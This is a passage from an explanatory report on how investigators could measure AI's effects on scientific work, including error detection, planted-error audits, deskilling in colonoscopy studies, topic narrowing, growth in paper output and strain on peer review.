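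An average time to detection is misleading when some errors haven't been found, because it leaves them out. If a laboratory finds six of ten known errors after three days on average, but hasn't found the other four after two months, the three-day average makes detection look faster than it was. It is better to report the share of errors found by the end of the first day, week and month. Brodeur and colleagues plotted this kind of curve and found that AI-led teams were slower than human-only teams to find their first major error. For the A-Lab, critics submitted their analysis about two months after the paper appeared, but the correction took more than two years. Investigators should record both times, since other scientists may keep relying on a result until they hear that it is in doubt.

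Fabricated citations are among the easiest errors to count, because anyone can look up whether a work exists. If one appears in print, probably none of the authors or reviewers tried to look it up. But a low count would not be very reassuring, since software can now remove invented references automatically. Citations to real papers that don't support the claim are much harder to catch, because an investigator has to read a sample of the cited papers to find them.

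### Planting errors on purpose

A laboratory's records show which errors people caught, but not how many they missed. To estimate the share missed, an investigator can plant errors in some of the AI's outputs before the scientists see them, for example by changing a unit or dropping a control, and count how many they notice. If they notice 28 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 55 to 82 percent. The interval should be wider if a few people received most of the planted errors.

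The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Any laboratory would catch a misplaced decimal point that gives a pipette volume of two litres, so planting errors that obvious would make laboratories seem more careful than they are. Investigators can start by collecting real errors from logs and planting similar ones in similar proportions. They also need to plant them rarely, because a scientist who finds three in one morning will start checking everything.

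The main ethical problem is that the method deceives people about their own work. Participants can agree beforehand to receive occasional altered outputs without knowing when. This will probably make them more careful than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be somewhat too high, but getting consent seems worth that bias. An ethics committee should review the plan, and supervisors should not see individual results, because a junior scientist could lose a job over an error the investigator planted.

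Planted errors can affect people who have not agreed to the study, including co-authors, patients and later readers of the paper. Investigators should therefore never plant an error that could injure someone, and should keep a list of every planted error with a fixed time for removing it. If nobody notices a changed concentration, for example, someone has to step in before the scientist prepares the solution. The scientist may still lose an hour of work, and investigators should tell participants about that risk in advance.

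Using copies of finished projects is safer because nobody will publish or act on them, but people may check an exercise differently from their own work. A study can also use errors that already exist, as Brodeur and colleagues did. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a smaller experiment of this kind, in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an AI agent. The organisers deliberately included two papers that earlier checkers could not reproduce perfectly, and did not tell the evaluators which they were.

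### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Investigators can also estimate the number of unseen errors without planting any. Two auditors examine the same set of outputs independently. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30, or 40 percent. If the second auditor finds 40 percent of all errors, then those 20 errors are 40 percent of the total, which must be about 50:

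Estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together the auditors found 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 42 to 69, which means between about 4 and 31 unseen errors.

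False alarms also distort the estimate. If five of the first auditor's 30 findings turn out not to be errors, and the second auditor did not report them, the estimated total falls to about 42. Someone therefore has to confirm every finding before doing the calculation.

The more serious problem is that both auditors may miss the same kinds of error. Imagine that there are really 64 errors, of which 16 are obvious and 48 are subtle:

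| | Real number | First auditor | Second auditor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Subtle errors | 48 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| All errors | 64 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The totals in the last row are unchanged, so the formula again estimates 50 errors, 12 of them unseen. But 26 are actually unseen, and 25 of those are subtle. The auditors often agree because both find the obvious errors, which makes them look more thorough than they are. Here the investigator can correct the estimate by applying the formula to each kind separately, which gives 16 obvious errors and 48 subtle ones.

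No calculation can account for errors that neither auditor could have found. If there were also 30 mislabelled sample tubes, two auditors working from the files would still report the same counts of 30, 20 and 12. Two experts who reread the A-Lab's X-ray patterns might agree and both be wrong, because some of the metals involved scatter X-rays so similarly that the patterns can hardly show whether their atoms are ordered. Two copies of the same language model would be a particularly poor pair of auditors because they are likely to overlook the same errors.

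Ideally, the auditors would use different methods. One could read the logs and code while the other repeats a sample of the measurements. The investigator can also plant a few errors of each kind in copies of the files before the audits begin. If neither auditor finds any of the planted labelling errors, the estimate does not cover labelling, and someone will have to check the tubes in the freezer.

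## How would a study detect lost skill and false understanding?

Auditors can find only the errors they know how to recognise. If scientists lose that knowledge, or wrongly believe they have it, a laboratory may record fewer errors because fewer people can recognise them. An investigator therefore has to test the scientists as well as their outputs.

### Three illusions, and how to test for them

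Messeri and Crockett (2024) make the best-known argument that AI could give scientists false understanding, in the *Nature* essay *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Scientists rely on what trusted colleagues know because nobody can know everything, but people easily mistake other people's knowledge for their own. In one experiment that the essay cites, participants who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for doing so. People make a similar mistake after searching the internet, and students who answer test questions with AI overestimate what they know.

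Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to trust AI tools much as they trust colleagues, because the tools seem objective and likely to ease a heavy workload. They argue that more accurate models would not remove the problem. That seems right, since people can misjudge their own understanding even when every output is correct.

The *illusion of explanatory depth* means believing that one understands something more deeply than one does. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy may believe they know what causes it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a simple test for this, in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things like zippers, then asked for a detailed explanation, and people's confidence fell. In a laboratory, an investigator could ask scientists to rate their understanding of two analyses, one done with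 AI and one without, and then to predict what would happen if they removed a variable. Because people overrate their understanding even without AI, the result would count against AI only if scientists overrated their understanding more for the AI-assisted analysis.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three assistant designs in an experiment with 85 participants. The standard design left people with a strong sense of understanding but the lowest measured learning. A design that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains.

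The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that one is exploring all the testable hypotheses when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose a group wants to know why a crop is failing. It can feed satellite images to a model, but studying the soil would take two summers of digging. An investigator could ask outside experts to list the plausible explanations at the start, record which ones the group tests over a year, and then ask each member what remains open. If the group has tested only explanations the model can test and its members believe they have covered nearly everything, they are under the illusion. If they mention the soil and say they don't have time to dig, they are not under the illusion, because they know they have narrowed their work.

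The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers. The simulated survey respondents in the first section matched real people's answers 85 percent of the time. That average could combine a 90 percent match for four-fifths of the people with a 65 percent match for the rest. An investigator could observe whether researchers ask for the breakdown before they use the simulations. For a stricter test, the investigator could give researchers the same labelled dataset, tell a random half that an AI labelled it and the other half that a human assistant did, and count their questions about how the labels were chosen. Fewer questions about the AI's labels would support Messeri and Crockett, and equal numbers would count against them.

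The essay is an argument, and most of the experiments it draws on took place outside laboratories. Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when scientists use AI for routine emails or for code they could have written themselves. They leave open whether expertise protects people, so an investigator should run these tests on both newcomers and experts.

### What researchers say while they work

For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, use AI tools and asked them to say what they were thinking. In video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants explored the literature with Research Rabbit, which follows citation links between papers, and Elicit, which summarises them. They also judged AI-written summaries and came up with research questions.

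Seven of the 15 participants raised the problem that AI output sounds equally confident whether or not a clear answer exists. Ten used AI only for peripheral tasks, such as organising papers, and eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. All 15 relied on signs of credibility, such as a familiar author.

A newcomer to a field can't use that last strategy because they don't know any of the authors yet. Most of the doctoral students were well advanced, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were widely available. The checking that Gautam and colleagues saw may depend on skills that participants learned without AI. One participant, an associate professor, doubted that students would know when a piece of information applies. The same study with first-year students might find much less checking.

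The participants also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful. The study did not test whether they understood the papers or how many errors they missed. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that assigned tasks and talking aloud can change how people behave, and they call for studies that follow researchers over time in their ordinary work. To detect lost skill, an investigator needs to measure the same people at least twice, months apart.

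### The closest measured case

Doctors have come closest to measuring deskilling at work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived.

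Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations, or 226 of 795. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations, or 145 of 648. The 95 percent interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

But the clinics also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could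 lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel would have helped to test this, but the study had none.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the 28.4 percent from before the clinics had any AI. A change in workload or patients could have lowered the later rates, both with and without the software. Deskilling could have done the same if doctors also search less carefully when the software is on.

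*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the total number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is strong for advanced adenomas, whose number hardly changed, but weaker for the total, which fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, with a confidence interval that only just includes no change.

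In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel, because the software had taken over part of the searching. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway that found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

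| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a rate after AI anywhere between about 23 percent, which would be a fall, and about 31 percent, which would be a rise, so a moderate loss remains possible. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial tested doctors after removing the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the tool.

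*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A single study is weak support for a general claim about medicine and is no evidence about science. Finding growths is one visual task that doctors repeat thousands of times, so a study can track their detection rate, but most scientific work has no comparable rate.

The design is still a good model because it compares the same people over time, uses an outcome that tissue samples can confirm, and switches the tool off on days that the doctors did not choose. It would be easiest to copy for repetitive scientific tasks, such as counting cells under a microscope. But a single laboratory would be too small. If ten scientists each did ten unaided tasks before and after, and their success rate fell from 80 to 74 percent, the 95 percent interval would run from a fall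 of about 18 points to a rise of about 6.

### Students who never learn the skill

Junior scientists may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. A before-and-after comparison can miss this because beginners normally improve. The scores below are invented, and all represent tests taken without AI.

| | First test | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced scientists who use AI | 80 | 74 | −6 |
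| Experienced scientists who do not | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| New students who use AI | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| New students who do not | 40 | 65 | +25 |

If the groups were otherwise similar, AI left the experienced scientists' scores 5 points lower than they would have been without it, and the students' 10 points lower, although the students' scores went up. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group of this kind. Its inexperienced doctors did their last examinations about two years after their first, so they might have improved more without AI. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better than conventionally trained ones, though the study had only six doctors.

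Work on doctoral students mostly covers what they and their seniors think about AI. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which draws on evidence from PhD researchers, points out that research tasks produce results and also teach the people who do them. What students learn may depend on which parts of a task they still think through. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, one respondent feared that senior researchers would stop giving students low-level work because teaching a student to do it takes longer than doing it with AI. A skills test might reveal that a student who no longer got this work had fallen behind, but the student's own AI logs would not show why. A study should therefore also record who does each task and how much time supervisors spend teaching.

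Experiments with other learners give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that the trial had 52 novice participants. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports two larger sets of results. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people and found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, but Liu and others found a drop of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 people.

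The way people used the assistant may explain some of this difference. In the first study, the gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, while in the second, the harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. A doctoral programme could test this by randomly assigning students to an assistant that only explains or one that also gives finished answers.

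### Measures that a laboratory could use

The most direct way to measure lost skill is to have people work without the tool for several days. The investigator can choose the dates at random and announce each one that morning, so that nobody postpones difficult work. Each person then does a standard task, which someone else scores without knowing who uses AI. One day is not enough, because people may be slow at first only because they have to find their old scripts. If they recover by the third day, they had probably lost a habit rather than a skill.

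Performance with AI is a poor substitute for a test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional AI, then without it again. Among those who used AI, results in the middle phase overestimated later unaided performance by 0.22 correct answers a minute, or about 6 percent. Some participants' accounts of their AI use also disagreed with the logs, so investigators should not rely on self-reports to determine who used it.

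*Delayed retention tests* show whether people still know something after they have stopped using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study by Barcaui in which 120 people learned with either a chatbot or traditional study methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In a laboratory, the test should use a new problem of the same kind, since a student may remember an answer without knowing how to reach it.

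*Predicted against actual success* is the earlier test of novices' false confidence, given repeatedly to the same scientists. If they overestimate their scores on unaided tasks by 5 points before the group adopts AI and by 15 points a year later, they have become worse at judging their own unaided performance.

*Asking scientists to explain their own methods* can expose gaps in understanding that a good result hides. The investigator picks a figure from a recent draft and asks the person who made it why they chose that statistical test and which data they left out. Some people can speak fluently about things they barely understand, so the investigator should also ask them to predict what would happen if one step changed, then run the changed analysis to check. A poor explanation does not by itself show that AI is responsible, because many scientists could not explain their statistics software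 before chatbots existed. The fairest comparison is with a figure the same person made without AI.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Few people would want scientists to go back to doing long calculations by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues take a similar view of medicine, comparing AI with calculators and autopilot. They argue that handing part of a task to a tool becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also weighs the few findings on AI against a large body of research on earlier technologies, which suggests the opposite.

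*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) rejects the comparison with calculators, because a calculator takes over a narrow procedure while generative AI takes over some of the thinking itself. How much thinking it takes over depends on the use. A student who asks AI to reformat a list of references loses very little, but one who asks it to interpret every result may lose a great deal. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and argues that students should likewise keep running experiments themselves even when a model has already predicted the outcome accurately.

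Losing a skill is harmful if people still need it to notice when the tool is wrong, to work when the tool is unavailable, or to learn something else that matters. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check an answer by multiplying, but a chemist who can't read an X-ray pattern has no similar shortcut for checking the software's interpretation. Investigators can test whether people need a skill for checking by planting errors in copies of the tool's output. If people with and without the skill both catch 70 percent of the errors, the laboratory can probably do without it for checking, but it can't if those without the skill catch only 40 percent. To find out whether people need the skill to learn others, investigators can teach both groups the next technique and compare how well they learn it.

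Not everyone in a laboratory needs every skill. A group of twelve may manage with two people who can read X-ray patterns, as long as the other ten bring them the doubtful cases. But people who can't read the patterns may not know which cases are doubtful, so the two experts should also check a random sample. The investigator should also ask who is learning to replace them. If nobody is, the group may still catch planted errors at a good rate until the two experts leave.

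## Which harms show only across a whole field?

Suppose twenty groups are studying the failing crop from the earlier example, and all of them give satellite images to a model because digging would take too long. Each has made a reasonable decision, but nobody has looked at the soil. An investigator who spent a year inside one of the groups would see a productive team and no harm. They would have to compare all twenty groups to notice the gap, which in a real field means comparing thousands of papers.

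### AI papers cover less ground

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

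The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. They mostly use older machine-learning methods, such as networks that classify images. A biologist who wrote code with ChatGPT and didn't mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user, so the study provides little evidence about chat assistants.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field, found the centre of each set and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. A single unusual paper can change this distance, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, of how evenly the papers were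 spread.

However, this compares AI papers with other papers, not a field before and after it adopted AI. AI papers could cluster together while the other 99 percent cover as wide a range of topics as before. The field itself narrows only if AI draws researchers away from questions they would otherwise have studied. Hao and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since AI use was more common on topics with plentiful data. But they measured how plentiful data were by how often words like "data" and "dataset" appeared in titles and abstracts, and AI papers probably use those words more often regardless of how much data a topic has.

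The study's other main finding is that "follow-on engagement", or how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other, is 22 percent lower when the earlier work used AI. For example, ten such papers form 45 pairs. If citations link nine of those pairs when the earlier work did not use AI, they would link about seven when it did. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers crowd around popular results without building on one another's work. A less worrying explanation is that people from unrelated areas may cite the same AI method and have no reason to cite each other. The team's own data fit this explanation fairly well, because the papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46 percent more ground than those citing other papers.

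It is also unclear how much a narrower range matters. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and how often its papers are cited or how far they break with earlier work. They take this as a sign that diversity does no damage, but the result is also no evidence that narrow subfields do worse. They also accept that overlapping work can help replication.

### Chat assistants and the choice of topic

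*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much papers differ in their terminology, before and after chat assistants arrived. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but most of the fall disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. Those papers had become more alike in wording rather than in subject. Diversity also fell in computer science, but there the field's subjects changed as researchers converged on deep learning and generative AI, which chat assistants need not have caused.

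Agents that propose their own research may have a stronger effect. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that their ideas covered 7.5 percent less ground than human papers in the same areas. Changing the model or agent framework helped only a little, so a field could not solve the problem just by having laboratories use different suppliers. But scientists discard most ideas and could choose to keep the unusual ones, so the finding matters most for laboratories that take their projects straight from an agent.

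### More papers, and polish that means less

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied the use of chat assistants in writing across 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, December 2025). The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared word frequencies in the two versions, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that AI had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged abstract. Adopters' output rose, relative to similar authors with no flagged abstracts, by 36 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social science, law and humanities).

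The team also measured how complex the writing was by sentence and word length. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

Authors with weak results may rely on AI more heavily, which would make their prose more complex, so this finding doesn't show that AI made the research worse. But it does suggest that reviewers can no longer treat careful prose as a rough sign of careful work. No laboratory would notice this loss, because each author's paper reads better than it would have without AI. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the reputation of the author or the university instead.

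### Does AI cause the extra papers?

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper, as the original study did, could by itself make output appear to rise. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a useless detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, and months with few papers are the most likely to meet that condition, so that month averages about 0.8 papers. Later months average one, so output seems to rise by 25 percent although nothing has changed. When Renault and colleagues flagged real papers at random, or for containing a common word such as "data", they got rises close to the one they found with an AI detector.

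In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. One new analysis took authors with flagged abstracts in 2023 and compared their output in early 2022 and early 2024, which avoids the low month. Output rose by 17 to 25 percent, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same method found no rise in data from before ChatGPT. With a stricter comparison group, the rise was about 7 percent. So adopters probably did publish more, but by less than the original figures suggest.

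Comparing scientists who adopt AI with those who don't can't by itself show what AI causes, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more AI-modified text among authors who post preprints often, in crowded research areas, and in shorter papers. Pressure to publish might lead a scientist both to start using AI and to write more short papers.

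The *Nature* study has a similar difficulty, because it counted anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI researcher. If every paper had a 1 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 3 percent chance of qualifying, and one with thirty would have a 26 percent chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented in the AI group even if AI did nothing for them. The AI researchers published 3.02 times as many papers a year as the others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But when Hao and colleagues matched scientists with similar early careers, the advantage by the tenth year shrank to about 10 percent more papers and 24 percent more citations.

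Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, counted arXiv submissions instead of trying to detect AI-written text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to late 2025, roughly the archive's historical rate. This is consistent with a modest gain for authors who use AI. If 15 percent of authors wrote 17 percent more papers, the total would rise by only 2.6 percent, which monthly fluctuations could easily hide.

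Since December 2025, however, those submissions have run 17 percent above trend. Contaldi links the change to the release of agents that can work on a problem for long periods with little supervision. The rise is largest in mathematics, where submissions went from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Most of that growth came from additional authors rather than a few people posting many papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites figures showing that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive AI use rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in August.

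The timing is suggestive, but Contaldi acknowledges that some other change in these fields could have produced the same pattern. The paper is also an example of what it describes. Contaldi, its only author, directed an AI agent that did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Contaldi also found that single-author papers rose by about 70 percent in a year in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics. In the *Nature* study, teams on AI papers had an average of two junior members, compared with 2.9 on other papers. If established scientists now use AI for work they once gave to students, a field could lose many training places without any group deciding to stop training people. Neither study can show whether this is happening, because arXiv does not record career stage and the *Nature* comparison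 covers mostly older methods.

### Why scientists might "do more, less well"

Even if AI saved time and made no mistakes, it could still lead to less thorough papers, according to a mathematical model in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In the model, a scientist first spends time finding out how valuable a project could be, then drops it or develops it. Development starts with the chores that any paper needs, such as figures and formatting. The scientist can then refine the work with follow-up experiments or extra checks, each of which adds less than the one before.

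A scientist stops refining a paper when another week on it would bring less benefit than a week on future projects. Duede and colleagues took this idea from research on foraging animals. A bird leaves a half-eaten bush sooner if the next bush is close by. AI makes the next project quicker to start, so the scientist also moves on sooner.

This illustration uses invented numbers. All projects are equally valuable, and finding a project and doing its chores together take 20 weeks. After *b* weeks of refinement, the scientist has obtained a fraction 1 − e^(−*b*/10) of the project's full value. The table shows what a scientist would do to get the most value per year.

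| | Finding and chores | Refinement | Papers a year | Share of value obtained per paper | Total value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 weeks | 15.1 weeks | 1.5 | 78% | 1.15 |
| AI halves finding and chores | 10 weeks | 11.5 weeks | 2.4 | 68% | 1.65 |
| AI doubles the speed of refinement | 20 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 1.8 | 86% | 1.50 |

In this model, scientists write more papers but do each one less well when AI speeds up finding projects or doing the chores. If it speeds up refinement, papers become more thorough. The model also predicts that scientists will be choosier about which projects they publish if AI helps them find good ones faster, and that they will publish results they would once have set aside if it helps with the chores.

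Less thorough papers are not necessarily bad for science. In the table, total value rises in both cases with AI, but the model leaves out the burden each paper places on reviewers and readers. With these numbers, that burden would have to equal about half the value of a fully developed project before halving the early work left science worse off. The scientist's benefit may also differ from the value to science, for example if a hiring committee counts papers and never reads the extra checks. The model assumes that time is the only scarce resource and that institutions do not respond, which is more plausible over two years than over twenty.

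An investigator could test the model by using dated laboratory records to measure the time from the first publishable result to submission, the number of follow-up experiments per paper and the share of projects that reach publication. A group that uses AI mainly for writing should do fewer follow-up experiments and publish more of its projects. A group that uses AI mainly to run further checks should become more thorough. If both groups changed in the same way, that would count against the model. The scientists in Google's survey put most of the time they saved back into research, so it would help to know whether they spent that time on new projects or on finishing old ones.

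Journal data offer only a weak test of whether AI-assisted writing lowers the quality of papers. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that in the social and behavioural sciences, AI-assisted writing was associated with about 0.46 extra papers per researcher in 2025 and a 1 percent rise in the standing of the journals that published them. That shows no fall in quality, but a journal's standing is little evidence of how thoroughly researchers checked a particular paper.

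### What happens to peer review

Total arXiv submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30 percent higher than a year earlier. Suppose a field's reviewers have 15,000 hours a year for 1,000 papers, enough for three reviewers to spend five hours each on every paper. If the field produces 1,300 papers and the reviewers find no extra time, each review gets less than four hours. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the errors in every paper, including those by people who never use AI.

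Authors might also respond to weaker checking by working less on the soundness of their claims and more on how good the claims look. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models this shift as checking becomes scarcer. In the model, authors stop working on soundness entirely if the reward for appearance is large enough. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also models reviewers who adapt, and examines when their choices reinforce what authors do. These models show how a decline could reinforce itself, but they are not evidence that one has started.

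Scientists often don't publish null results (experiments that found no effect), so the published average overstates effects. Another simulation suggests that AI could worsen this long-standing problem. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a simulated field learned most from a mixture of human and AI work, and heavy use of AI did more damage when more null results went unpublished. Scientists know about their own laboratory's null results, but only a comparison across laboratories would show how much the published average overstates effects.

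Limits on submissions may not relieve reviewers much. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two new papers a month from each submitter. Contaldi found no visible drop in submissions in the first three weeks, which makes sense if most of the increase comes from many people posting one or two papers each.

### How much text AI has touched

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI help with writing or editing. They examined almost 1.2 million open-access papers for 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared. They used each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 to project its later use, then compared the projection with its actual use.

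The word "these", for example, appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33 percent without AI. AI can only have added the word to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. To account for the 17-point difference, AI must have processed at least a quarter of those abstracts. If authors are equally likely to use AI whether or not their abstracts would have contained "these", it processed at least a quarter of all abstracts. Combining many words and searching whole papers raises this minimum to 89 percent. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier method, based only on the gap between the two percentages, and found that AI had processed at least 13.5 percent of abstracts from 2024. The new method gives a minimum of 31 percent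 for that year.

A few edited sentences can be enough to leave a trace, so the 89 percent figure does not mean that AI wrote most of the text. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in the discussion section (68 percent) as in the methods section (32 percent). The estimate also depends on a projection three years ahead. People may have picked up the marker words from reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high, or started avoiding them, which would make it too low.

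If the estimate is roughly right, studies that compare users with non-users have fewer and fewer non-users to study, at least in biomedicine. The few who remain may be unusual, and the detector may have missed some users among them. Tools that judge individual texts are less reliable. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that some of them perform poorly on text from newer models and that they can wrongly flag authors who write in a second language. A study that used such a tool could count those authors as AI users even though they wrote every word themselves.

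### The case for optimism

People writing in a second language may benefit most from AI. In the *Science* study, scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases in output after adoption, ranging from 43 percent on arXiv to 89 percent on bioRxiv. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24 to 46 percent. Renault and colleagues' criticism applies to these figures too, so their sizes are doubtful, and names are only a rough guide to first language. But people who found writing in English hardest could plausibly gain most from help with it.

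Judging papers by their prose always favoured native English speakers, whatever the quality of their research. If reviewers can no longer rely on polished prose as a signal, a good experiment described in awkward English may get a fairer hearing, provided that reviewers have time to judge the experiment itself.

AI may also broaden what scientists read. When Microsoft added a chat assistant to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening more books and newer, less-cited papers than people who came through Google. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar shift in what AI adopters cited. This is evidence against the fear that AI will send everyone to the same famous papers, though reading more widely may not lead scientists to study a wider range of topics.

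### Designs that could settle the question

The Bing comparison is fairly convincing because Microsoft, not the scientists, chose the date. A university could go further by giving its departments access to a new research agent in random order, a few months apart. Investigators would compare departments that have the agent with those still waiting. This would avoid confusing the agent's effects with differences between keen adopters and everyone else, without any need to detect AI text. It would also separate the effect of the new agent from that of older machine learning.

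When investigators cannot randomly assign access to an AI tool, they can compare people before and after they adopt it, alongside similar people who did not adopt it. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) does this for authors with high and low rates of AI writing, using the gap between them in 2022 as the baseline. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, but not the effect of a new job or grant that arrived at the same time as the tool.

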